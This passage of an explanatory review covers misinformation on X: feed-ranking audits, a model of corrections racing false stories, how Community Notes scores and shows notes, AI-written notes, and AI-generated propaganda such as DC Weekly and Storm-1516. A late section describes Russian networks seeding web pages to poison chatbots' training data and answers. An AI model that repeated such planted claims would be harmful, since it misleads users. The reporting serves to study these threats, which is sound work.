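The most important limitation is that the threshold does not seem to identify false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts without telling it how credible the linked sources were. The threshold lowered the posts rated misleading slightly less than the others. They also looked at 851 posts with Community Notes, nearly all of which described the post as misleading. These posts relied less on likes and reposts than similar posts without notes, so the threshold would have penalised them slightly less too.

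One possible reason is that people reply to misleading posts to dispute them. Zhang and colleagues found such comments under almost all the misleading posts they studied. A system that treats every reply as a sign of quality would rank a false post higher for attracting corrections. Li and Gao did get the threshold to lower misleading posts more by adding a program that judged the posts' text. This remains a small demonstration because they trained the program on the same 400 posts, although they always scored a post with a version that had not been trained on it.

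Replies can also come from anger. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), 715 American X users described their values and let the researchers collect their feeds in September and October 2024. The posts X promoted tended to conflict with those values more than other posts did. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reports that replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the users' interactions but often went to posts that conflicted with their values. Epstein told Gault there was some evidence that the system learned more from replies than from more common reactions.

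The study was observational, so it does not prove that replies caused the mismatch. But it covers the same platform and part of the same election campaign as Li and Gao's data, so it is hard to assume that the replies in their data were thoughtful. A threshold that required replies might reduce the exposure of some low-credibility sources but also reward posts that start arguments.

### Audits of the real feed

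Audits avoid the problems of a simulation by recording what X shows people. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared the first ten posts in 806 users' ranked timelines with the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The ranked posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward the reader's political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts in their ranked timelines.

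The audit did not check whether the posts were true. Since low-credibility sources provoke more outrage, ranking that favours angry posts could spread their stories further, but it could do the same for true stories that provoke as much outrage. Milli and colleagues also built a timeline from the posts users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, though it may have shown people more posts they already agreed with.

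In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts that X's chronological and ranked feeds would each show. News organisations supplied 26.7 per cent of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3 per cent in the ranked one, while the share from political activists was 21.5 per cent in the chronological feed and 27.3 per cent in the ranked one. The ranked feed could therefore contain more falsehoods, since activists don't have editors, but the researchers did not measure accuracy.

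Later that year, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, found evidence that ranking could help reliable news. They used a browser extension to give 243 users a week of the ranked timeline and a week of the chronological one, in random order. The ranked timeline contained less news, but the news came from less extreme and slightly more reliable sources. This is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' result, because a feed can contain fewer news posts but somewhat better ones. It conflicts with the idea that ranking always favours unreliable sources. However, Li and Gao cite a 2024 audit by Corsi that found X amplifying low-credibility content, so the evidence is mixed.

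Wang and colleagues rated the sources of news links, so they would have missed a false claim that an activist posted without a link. Li and Gao's study has the same gap, and only about one in ten of its posts contained a link.

### When ranking changes what people post

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can also miss effects that build up over time. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one began following more conservative activists, and their opinions on several political issues became more conservative. Switching ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that users kept following accounts they had found through ranking and seeing their posts. A chronological feed may therefore still reflect earlier ranking, so audits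 that use it as a baseline could understate ranking's effects.

Ranking may affect writers as well as readers. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread and gradually change what they post. This would strengthen the advantage of fabricators, who can invent whatever gets the most response. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers would not detect the effect, because writers would still be writing for everyone else's ranked feeds. The article is a commentary and does not measure how much ranking has changed the supply of false stories.

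Researchers could test a reply threshold on real users without X's help. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to reorder posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, and 9,386 people kept it installed for at least a week. A similar experiment could show whether the threshold reduces exposure to false claims or simply shows people more arguments. X would have to apply the threshold much more widely to reveal whether writers would adapt by provoking more replies.

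## Community Notes and the late arrival of corrections

Gaumont, Panahi and Chavalarias (2018) compared how often people shared false stories and their debunkings on Twitter in *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, a study of the 2017 French presidential election. Many people wrongly attribute this comparison to Vosoughi and colleagues. Gaumont and colleagues searched almost 60 million posts and reposts for links to 179 false stories listed by the newspaper *Le Monde* and to the articles in which *Le Monde* debunked them. People shared each false story 27.3 times on average and each debunking 7.12 times.

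The real gap may be smaller. The researchers counted only *Le Monde*'s debunkings and missed those in other newspapers. They also combined links to all the listed pages that carried a false story, whereas each debunking was a single article. The totals were small (4,888 shares of false stories and 1,275 of debunkings) and don't show which spread faster.

Debunkings reached a wider range of political groups than false stories did. Gaumont and colleagues sorted accounts into communities whose members mostly reposted one another, and found that false stories circulated in about four communities on average and debunkings in about eight. However, the debunkings circulated mostly among people who were not spreading the false stories. The communities around the conservative candidate François Fillon and the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen posted 3,567 links to false stories and 23 to debunkings.

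### How fast a correction would have to travel

Van der Hofstad and Shneer proved in *It is hard to kill fake news* (2023) that a false story can stay ahead of a correction even when people pass the correction on much faster.

In their model, a false story starts with one person in a very large random network, and the correction starts from the same person, at the same time or later. Both messages pass along every connection, each after a random delay. Anyone who receives the correction believes it at once, stops spreading the false story and passes on the correction. People who receive the correction first never accept the falsehood.

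A faster correction eventually catches up with a false story along any single chain of people. But the chains keep branching, and the false story can keep spreading if it stays ahead on only some of them. Suppose each person has an average of ν further contacts, and each extra step multiplies the chance that the false story is still ahead on a given chain by ρ, which is less than 1. The expected number of chains on which the false story is still ahead is then multiplied by ν × ρ at each step, so it grows if ν × ρ is greater than 1.

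To find ρ, let F be the time the false story takes to cross one connection and C the time the correction takes. Each step adds C − F to the false story's lead. For any positive number s, e^(s × lead) is never negative and is above 1 whenever the lead is positive, so its average is at least the chance that the false story is still ahead. Because the steps are independent, its average after n steps is the one-step average raised to the power n.

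Suppose that both delays are independent and exponential, which means that a message that hasn't yet crossed a connection is always equally likely to cross it in the next minute. If the correction is k times as fast as the false story, the average for one step is

k ÷ (k − s) × 1 ÷ (1 + s)

This is smallest when s is (k − 1) ÷ 2, because k − s and 1 + s are then both equal to (k + 1) ÷ 2. The smallest value is

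ρ = 4k ÷ (1 + k)²

This is only an upper limit on how slowly the chance can shrink, but a known result on random walks shows that the chance does shrink at about this rate. The false story can therefore escape when 4k ÷ (1 + k)² is greater than 1 ÷ ν. Solving for k shows that the correction is certain to stop the story only if k is at least (√ν + √(ν − 1))².

| Further contacts per person (ν) | How many times faster the correction must be |
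|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 17.9 |
| 10 | 38.0 |
| 50 | 198.0 |

If each person has ten further contacts, a false story can stay ahead of even a correction that spreads ten times as fast. Each step cuts the story's chance of staying ahead on a given chain of contacts to about a third of what it was, but there are ten times as many chains. The correction may still catch the story everywhere if it does so in the first few steps.

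A false story "escapes" here if it can reach any number of people, however large, in a big enough network. It can do so without reaching a fixed share of the network, such as 1 per cent. With exponential delays, any correction that spreads faster than the false story prevents it from reaching a fixed share. Van der Hofstad and Shneer's proof suggests that if the correction is twice as fast, the false story's reach grows no faster than roughly the square root of the network's size. In a network 100 times as large, the story would reach about ten times as many people, or a tenth of the previous share.

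This protection can fail in networks with extreme hubs. If the false story reaches the hubs before the correction does, it can spread to a fixed share of the network almost immediately. This may matter for social media, where a few accounts have tens of millions of followers.

The model assumes that everyone passes on whatever they receive, which exaggerates how easily false stories escape. A real story with an R below 1 dies out without any correction, so the figure of 38 is not an estimate for a real platform. But the model also assumes that everyone believes and shares the correction, and the Facebook fee hoax showed that this can be far from true.

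### How X decides which notes to show

X displays a Community Note under the false post, so the note doesn't have to spread from person to person. The note also stays with the post when someone reposts it, whereas a Snopes comment on Facebook appeared under only one copy of a rumour.

Users who have joined the programme can propose a note of up to 280 characters. Other contributors then rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X doesn't simply show the notes with the highest average rating, since a large political group could then outvote everyone else. In simplified form, its program models each rating as

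baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program estimates all of these terms from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. The viewpoints it infers still correspond closely to left and right, according to Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). X shows a note if its estimated helpfulness passes a threshold.

For example, suppose the baseline is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Ninety left-wing raters find note A helpful and ten right-wing raters do not. A slant of −0.5 fully accounts for these ratings, predicting 1 (helpful) on the left and 0 (not helpful) on the right, so the note's helpfulness is 0. Note B is rated helpful by 80 per cent of each group. The average is 0.8 on both sides, which gives a slant of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.3. Note B therefore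 scores higher, although a larger share of raters found note A helpful.

The real software also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that, in practice, a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear. They work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, which runs it.

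Waiting for agreement delays notes, and on divisive subjects agreement may never come. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites research showing that accurate notes are less likely to appear on more polarising content. This is a serious weakness if political falsehoods still spread further than other kinds, as they did in the 2018 Twitter study.

### What happens after a note appears

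The best evidence on the effect of notes comes from *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, which Isaac Slaughter and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2025. They tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 that had proposed notes. X showed a note on 6,757 of them.

The researchers compared each of these posts with a weighted blend of similar posts on which no note appeared. Suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears, and two other posts had 800 and 1,200 at the same age. Weighted equally, those two also average 1,000. If they later reach 1,100 and 1,700, their average rises to 1,400. If the post with the note reaches only 1,200, the researchers would estimate that the note prevented 200 of the 400 further reposts expected without it. The real blends drew on up to 1,000 posts and also matched views, likes, replies, followers and the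 shape of the cascade.

Some of the posts in the blends may have had no note because they were accurate, and accurate posts might have spread differently. But the results changed little when Slaughter and colleagues used only posts whose proposed notes had scored highly, or when they also matched the text of the posts. They then repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour early and, as expected, found no effect during that hour.

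Notes had a large effect on later reposts but a much smaller effect on total reposts. The table gives the results 48 hours after the note appeared, when most posts had almost finished spreading. The researchers' estimates can also be used to calculate how much of each reaction came before the note.

| | Fall after the note appeared | Share that came before the note | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
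| Reposts | 46.1% | 75% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 70% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 68% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 59% | 5.5% |

Without a note, the average post would have had 2,234 reposts. The note prevented 259, or 46.1 per cent of the reposts that would otherwise have come after it, which implies a total of about 562 (259 ÷ 0.461). The other 1,672, three quarters of all reposts, came before the note, so even a note that stopped all further reposting would have reduced the total by only a quarter.

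Notes that appeared sooner prevented more. Slaughter and colleagues divided the posts into four equal groups by how long the note took.

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Share of reposts still to come | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 2% | 0.1% |

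The fall in later reposts is similar in the first three groups, so the main disadvantage of a slow note is that fewer reposts are left to prevent by the time it appears. Posts that got fast notes may also have differed in other ways. In the slowest group, views and replies grew faster than expected after the note appeared, which suggests that a late note can draw attention back to an old post.

Other studies have found similar effects. X's randomised test found that people who could see notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost posts with notes. Chuai and colleagues, using a different statistical method, estimated that notes cut later reposts by 46 to 55 per cent in the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied. They also found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

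### Why the cascades became shallower

Notes also changed the shape of cascades, reducing maximum depth from 16.6 steps to 15.9 and structural virality from 6.19 to 5.95 on average. Smaller cascades are usually shallower, so Slaughter and colleagues compared posts with and without notes whose cascades had grown by the same amount. These cascades were about equally broad, but those of posts with notes were still shallower and had lower structural virality.

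Cascades with and without notes differ even at equal size, which suggests that notes discourage reposting more among people far from the original poster than among the poster's own followers. If a note reduced R equally for everyone, the two kinds of cascade should look alike at equal size, as true and false ones did in Juul and Ugander's analysis. Followers may share the poster's beliefs or feel some loyalty to them, while people who see the post through a chain of reposts have less reason to ignore the note.

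This result is less certain than the fall in reposts, because the researchers had to infer the trees.

### Most notes never appear

These effects apply only to posts where X shows a note. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X showed 10.0 per cent of them, and 30.2 per cent of those later disappeared as their ratings changed.

The share has since fallen. It was 9.6 per cent from September 2025 to March 2026, based on counts of public data in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a think tank. Figures from Miller and colleagues imply roughly 7 per cent for June 2026, though some of that month's notes were still collecting ratings at the time of the count. Most notes that X doesn't show are held back because they have too few ratings or raters disagree about them, not because raters rejected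 them.

In the 2023 data, X showed notes on 16.9 per cent of the posts for which someone had proposed one, and those posts lost 11.6 per cent of their reposts. If all the posts had been equally popular, notes would have prevented only roughly 2 per cent of reposts across the whole group. The actual figure may be higher, because popular posts attract more raters. The calculation leaves out misleading posts for which nobody proposed a note, and their number is unknown.

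### Notes written by AI

In July 2025 X began letting people use automated programs to write notes, and it admitted the first AI writer that September. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3 per cent of the notes that X showed, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. An earlier count in the Columbia Journalism Review put the share at 5 to 10 per cent a day. Human contributors still rate every note, and AI notes must pass the same threshold as notes written by people.

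The largest AI writer is X's own. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown. X was showing 86 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer arrived. AI may not account for the whole increase, but 42 per cent of the posts with a note in June had proposals only from AI. People might have written notes for some of those posts if AI had not done so first.

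Whether AI notes seem better than human ones depends on how researchers compare them. In the data that the R Street Institute examined, X showed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human notes. But AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, so the two rates come from different sets of posts.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X showed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. But the AI notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all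 rated the AI notes more favourably, though the difference was small on the right.

Raters who criticised a note called it incorrect about equally often whether AI (24 per cent) or a person (23 per cent) had written it. The main weakness of AI notes was that they were unnecessary, a reason critics gave for 37 per cent of them and 26 per cent of human notes. Often the AI had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally. R Street Institute gives the example of an AI note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, although the post was a joke.

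Raters from both sides can approve a note that is wrong, so their ratings are not an independent check of accuracy. A few AI note writers that share the same sources or underlying model could make the same mistakes on many posts.

### Writing time and rating time

A note can be late because nobody has written it yet or because raters haven't yet agreed on it. In a sample of health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours from the post to the first note, and another 7.2 hours before the note got a verdict.

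AI can shorten the time it takes to write a note. When both X's AI writer and someone else proposed notes on a post, the AI writer was first 60 per cent of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. The AI writer still has to wait for users to show that a post may need a note. In June 2026, the median post was about three hours old when it reached the largest list available to AI writers, though a tenth of posts got there within nine minutes.

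There is less evidence that AI shortens the rating time. R Street Institute found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to get a verdict and human notes 6.3 hours, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures leave out the many notes that never got a verdict. Rating became faster during the study for human notes as well as AI notes.

Writing a note sooner might still help it pass the rating process. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes written soon after a post were more likely to appear and took less time to do so. But popular posts may attract both quick writers and many raters, so writing speed may not be the cause.

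A simple model shows why both delays matter. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite an average repost half-life of 6.25 hours, which is how long a post takes to receive half its reposts. Suppose the number of reposts still to come keeps halving every 6.25 hours, and a note prevents 46.1 per cent of those remaining when it appears. The top row of the table uses the delays for health posts.

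| Hours to write | Hours to rate | Reposts still to come | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 7.2 | 14% | 7% |
| 1 | 7.2 | 40% | 19% |
| 10.4 | 1 | 28% | 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 37% |

Real reposting declines more slowly than in this model, so the model underestimates the effect of late notes. But it shows that writing notes very quickly would achieve only about half as much as both writing and rating them quickly.

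Raters may also have trouble keeping up. Arora and colleagues report that the number of proposed notes rose by 59 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. The shortage of ratings could get worse if language models make false posts easier to produce. AI writers can reduce the burden by proposing fewer weak notes. X's AI writer tries to predict which of its notes will succeed and deletes some of the others after as few as three ratings. Its notes received only 22 per cent of all ratings in June 2026, although they made up more than half of the notes that X showed.

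### Answers and notes that need no new vote

People can avoid the wait for raters by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether a post is true. But Bobek and colleagues found that few others see the reply, so a quick answer may do little to slow the post. The answer also appears without anyone having to approve it. X now treats such questions as a sign that a post may need a note and uses them to choose posts for AI writers. One user's question can therefore lead to a correction that everyone sees, but only after raters agree on it.

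Another way to save time is to reuse notes that raters have already approved. X does this for images and videos, showing an existing note on other posts that contain the same media. Arora and colleagues tested whether this could work for written claims on another platform, Bluesky. They took 340 claims that had received notes on X in late May 2026 and found 140 of them on Bluesky, in 916 claim-post matches. In 48 per cent of these matches, X had already approved a note when the Bluesky post appeared, so the post could have carried a correction from the start.

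Deciding whether an old note fits a new post is difficult. When the researchers tested an automated system, about 27 per cent of the notes it attached did not apply. In one kind of error, the system matched a vague remark about "that guy" to a note about a particular celebrity. Notes can also go out of date, for example when a court case moves on or a government changes a policy. Reusing a note avoids the wait for a new vote, but it also bypasses the raters who might have noticed that the note no longer applied.

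## Generative text and the cost of fabricating news

A language model can write a false story as quickly as it can write a Community Note. Fabricators no longer have to pay a writer for each story, which could change how many false stories readers see even if readers respond to them just as they did in 2018. Most of the evidence on this compares falsehoods made with AI to falsehoods made without it, and little of it compares false stories with true ones or with corrections.

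### The propaganda site that switched to AI

The best-documented case is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and listed journalists who did not exist. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence campaign. The site had helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about President Volodymyr Zelensky buying luxury yachts.

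Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the site in *Generative propaganda* because its operators had started using a language model partway through the campaign. The researchers saved the site's archive before the BBC published its report and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

The researchers dated DC Weekly's switch to generative AI to 20 September 2023. Until then, they could trace every article to another website, usually the hyperpartisan Gateway Pundit or the Russian state outlet RT. DC Weekly had copied the text word for word, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with its own. From 20 September, searches for the articles' wording found no matches, but the facts, quotations and pictures often matched an article that another site had published the same day. One article from the first day included a sentence saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.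 A few others contained model-generated notes about the slant requested in the instructions, such as favouring Republicans over Democrats.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in an earlier, busier period. Wack and colleagues chose that period because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. They acknowledge that something else, such as the number of staff, may have changed at the same time.

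Copying an article already cost almost nothing, so savings on writing can't fully explain the increase. The model may have helped mainly by changing the slant of articles. The operators no longer depended on a few sites that already shared their views, and could rewrite articles from Fox News or translate articles from Russian state media. They also used AI to score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

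Wack and colleagues concluded that the site also covered a wider range of topics. They used a topic model to describe each article as a mixture of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of the mixture:

H = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the article about topic i. An article about a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it.

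This is weak evidence of a wider range, because the researchers averaged the entropy of individual articles. A site that published one article on each of 28 topics would score 0, while a site that published the same half-war, half-crime article every day would score 0.69. The increase shows that individual articles mixed more topics. The longer list of source websites is better evidence that the site as a whole became more varied.

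The researchers also used a program to score how well each article matched certain subjects. From June to October, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for domestic American news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The war between Israel and Hamas began in October, but guns and crime still became more prominent when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators intended this change or whether it was a side effect of the new method.

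The researchers showed some of the articles to 880 Americans to test whether they had become less persuasive. They used ten articles from before the switch and ten from after, all about the war in Ukraine. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods and were no less willing to share the newer articles.

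DC Weekly had copied the older articles from other outlets, so the test suggests that the model wrote about as persuasively as those outlets' writers. Twenty articles about one war are too few to rule out a modest difference.

Most of the 22,889 articles served to make the site look genuine when it published a fabricated story. AI therefore helped the site produce more of these supporting articles, but the study does not show that the campaign fabricated more stories or that more people read them.

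The campaign continued after it was exposed and soon opened similar sites. Researchers now call it Storm-1516, and EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* describes false stories about Zelensky that it circulated in several languages. Maitland and Lee's *400 and Counting* (2025) reports that Russian influence operations overtook official state media in 2025 as the largest source of the false claims about the war that the ratings company NewsGuard had debunked. It singles out Storm-1516 as increasingly prolific, though a count of false claims does not show how many people saw them. The campaign was still active in September 2026, when it was targeting the Baltic states (DFRLab, *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states*, 2026).

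### When a false story pays

Publishing a story pays if

expected views × value per view > cost

The value of a view may be the advertising revenue it brings or, for a government, what it would pay to show one reader the story. If a view is worth $0.002, an article that costs $20 to write needs 10,000 views to break even, while one that costs $0.02 needs ten.

Fabricated news costs money to distribute as well as to write. If distribution costs $5 per article, cheap text lowers the total cost by a much smaller percentage than it would if writing were the only cost.

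| | Article by a person | Article by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | $20 | $0.02 |
| Views needed if distribution is free | 10,000 | 10 |
| Views needed if distribution costs $5 | 12,500 | 2,510 |

Writing becomes 1,000 times cheaper in both cases, but with paid distribution the number of views needed falls by only about 80%.

Cheap text also allows more attempts. This matters because a few posts get most of the reach, and a fabricator may need only one large success. If each article independently has a chance q of becoming a hit, the chance that at least one of n articles does so is

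1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose one article in 1,000 becomes a hit.

| Articles published | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 240 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

If distribution is free, $20 buys one article at the old price and 1,000 at the new price. An increase like DC Weekly's, from 100 articles to 240, would roughly double the chance that at least one article spreads widely.

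But this assumes that the thousandth article is as good as the first and that the articles don't compete for the same readers. If each cheap article were only a tenth as likely to become a hit, 1,000 of them would have the same 9.5 per cent chance of producing at least one hit as 100 of the better ones.

### The person who checks the drafts

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated the cost of writing short social media posts. He took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from press reports about Russian propaganda workers. The average cost of a human-written post came to $0.44. At the prices companies charged in 2023, a language model could write a post of the same length for $0.0006 to $0.0024.

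Musser did not expect most campaigns to publish whatever the model wrote. In his main model, a person reviews every draft and rejects the unusable ones. In simplified notation, each usable post then costs

(W ÷ a + m) ÷ p

W is the cost of writing a post by hand, a is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write one, m is the model's charge per draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Musser assumed that reviewing was two to ten times as fast as writing. On average, using the model saved money once about a quarter of its drafts were usable. If three quarters were usable, costs would fall by about two thirds, saving more than $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts.

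The table assumes that reviewing is five times as fast as writing, and treats the model's text as free except in the second row. Prices have fallen sharply since 2023, but this barely changes the result. In 2023, GPT-3.5 already cost a thirtieth as much as GPT-4.

| Method | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| A person writes every post | 44 cents |
| A person reviews every draft and half are usable, at GPT-4's 2023 price | 18.1 cents |
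| The same, with free text | 17.6 cents |
| A person reviews every draft and all are usable | 8.8 cents |
| A person reviews one draft in 100 and all are usable | 0.09 cents |

Nearly all the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. A better model reduces this cost by producing fewer bad drafts, and an operator who stops reading most drafts reduces it much further.

At least one campaign used existing models rather than wait for better ones. Only weeks after Musser's paper appeared, DC Weekly published articles that still contained the model's notes, so nobody can have read them carefully first. *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (NBC News, 2025) reported on nine influence campaigns examined by the analytics company Graphika. All nine increasingly used AI, often badly. A campaign that tolerates obvious mistakes can skip most of the reviewing that Musser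 included.

His model leaves out fake accounts and distribution, which he notes can cost more than writing. The Russian campaign around the 2016 American election suggests how much they matter. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 people published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, or about 2.5 per person. At Musser's rates, one full-time writer could produce at least 200 short posts a week. Either the count misses much of the team's output, or the team spent most of its time on something other than writing.

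### Do AI-made falsehoods spread further?

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, compared AI-made misinformation on X with other misinformation. They collected 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had received a Community Note. They used a language model to identify posts flagged in their notes as containing AI-generated material, and counted these as AI-made. This gave them 6,024 posts, or 7.3 per cent of the total.

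| | AI-made | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with an image | 54.2% | 43.1% |
| Posts with a video | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Posts with no media | 12.6% | 30.2% |
| Posts rated hard to believe | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Average followers of the author | 596,000 | 882,000 |
| Average reposts | 1,621 | 1,387 |

After the researchers controlled for subject, tone, type of media and the author's account, AI-made posts still had 15.9 per cent more reposts and 12.3 per cent more views than other misleading posts. They were reposted more even though they came from smaller accounts and seemed less believable. They were more often about entertainment, so many people may have shared them as amusing pictures rather than as news.

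These results provide little evidence about machine-written text. Only about 760 of the AI-made posts had no image or video attached, and some of those linked to one. The researchers controlled for the type of media but did not estimate AI's effect separately for text-only posts. Their method would also miss most machine-written text, because users can often recognise a fake picture but cannot reliably tell whether a machine wrote a paragraph. Many posts in the comparison group may therefore contain such text.

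The sample also includes only posts that drew enough attention for raters to approve a note. If AI produced thousands of false posts that nobody noticed, they would be missing from the data, and the average AI-made falsehood could spread much less than these figures suggest. The study offers some evidence that AI-made pictures and videos help a falsehood spread once people notice it, but it can't show whether AI-written text does the same.

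### Websites with few human readers

The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" propaganda network repeats articles across hundreds of web addresses. Its sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that the network mainly targets the programs that collect text for language models. A false claim could then reach people through a chatbot's answer, even if nobody visited the site.

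Leaked plans from a Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, describe this aim on a larger scale. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained 73 of the agency's documents. One plan called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, to influence search results and chatbots. Another involved imitations of Wikipedia, and the agency built at least three before the hosting company blocked them. These plans may exaggerate what the agency can deliver, and they do not show that the German pages exist.

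The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested whether such material reaches chatbots' answers. Researchers asked two language models about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of the 128 answers counted for it.

The researchers chose subjects with few reliable sources, so the figure does not describe chatbots' answers in general. Few people may ever ask about such subjects. But the result shows that counting visitors can miss part of a website's audience. Under the break-even formula, a page with no human visitors might still pay for itself if a chatbot repeated its content to enough people.

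### Is attention the real limit?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. People can read only a small part of what is already online, and false stories were plentiful before language models existed. If attention and demand limit how much false news people read, most of the false stories that AI adds will go unread or be read in place of other false stories.

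The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises similar arguments about quality and personalisation. More polished work may not help a fabricator, for example when a rough video looks more authentic. Generative AI also does little to improve the systems that deliver tailored messages to particular people, and most recipients pay little attention to those messages.

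Evidence from before generative AI fits this view. On Facebook in 2020, a small share of users accounted for most of the exposure to low-credibility sources, and they mostly saw these sources through accounts they had chosen to follow. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which 1 per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the content from the 2016 Russian campaign, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

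The 2024 elections further tested the objection. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. This is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about smaller effects, which are hard to detect in an election result, or about the more capable systems that appeared later.

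Even if people read no more false stories than before, cheap text could change which ones they read. In the earlier example of the reporter and the fabricator, the most striking of 19 invented stories scored 95 out of 100 on average and drew 85 shares per 1,000 readers. With 999 inventions to choose from, the most striking would average 99.9 and draw about 90 shares. Having about fifty times as many ideas would increase sharing by only 6 per cent, which supports the view that extra supply soon makes little difference. But when infectiousness (R) is close to 1, even this small an increase can double the average size of a cascade.

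Cheap generated text could also make it profitable to write false stories for small audiences. Suppose 500 people would read a false story about their town council. At $0.002 a view, the story would earn $1, which wouldn't cover the cost of a $20 article but would cover a two-cent one. If thousands of towns were like this, fabricators could find new readers without increasing anyone's appetite for false news, though they would still need a cheap way to reach those readers.

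### Text written for a particular audience

Another reply to Simon, Altay and Mercier is that AI can increase demand by tailoring a story to its readers. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein discuss this possibility in the McCourt School's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*. Older fake accounts often misused slang or sounded unnatural, while a language model can write convincingly in the style of a particular community.

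In *Designed to Spread*, Qian, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting ordinary social media posts about the Olympics to suit their audience raised the posts' predicted spread by about 21 per cent. When 100 users of X compared original and rewritten posts, they said they were more likely to share the rewritten version in 64 per cent of comparisons.

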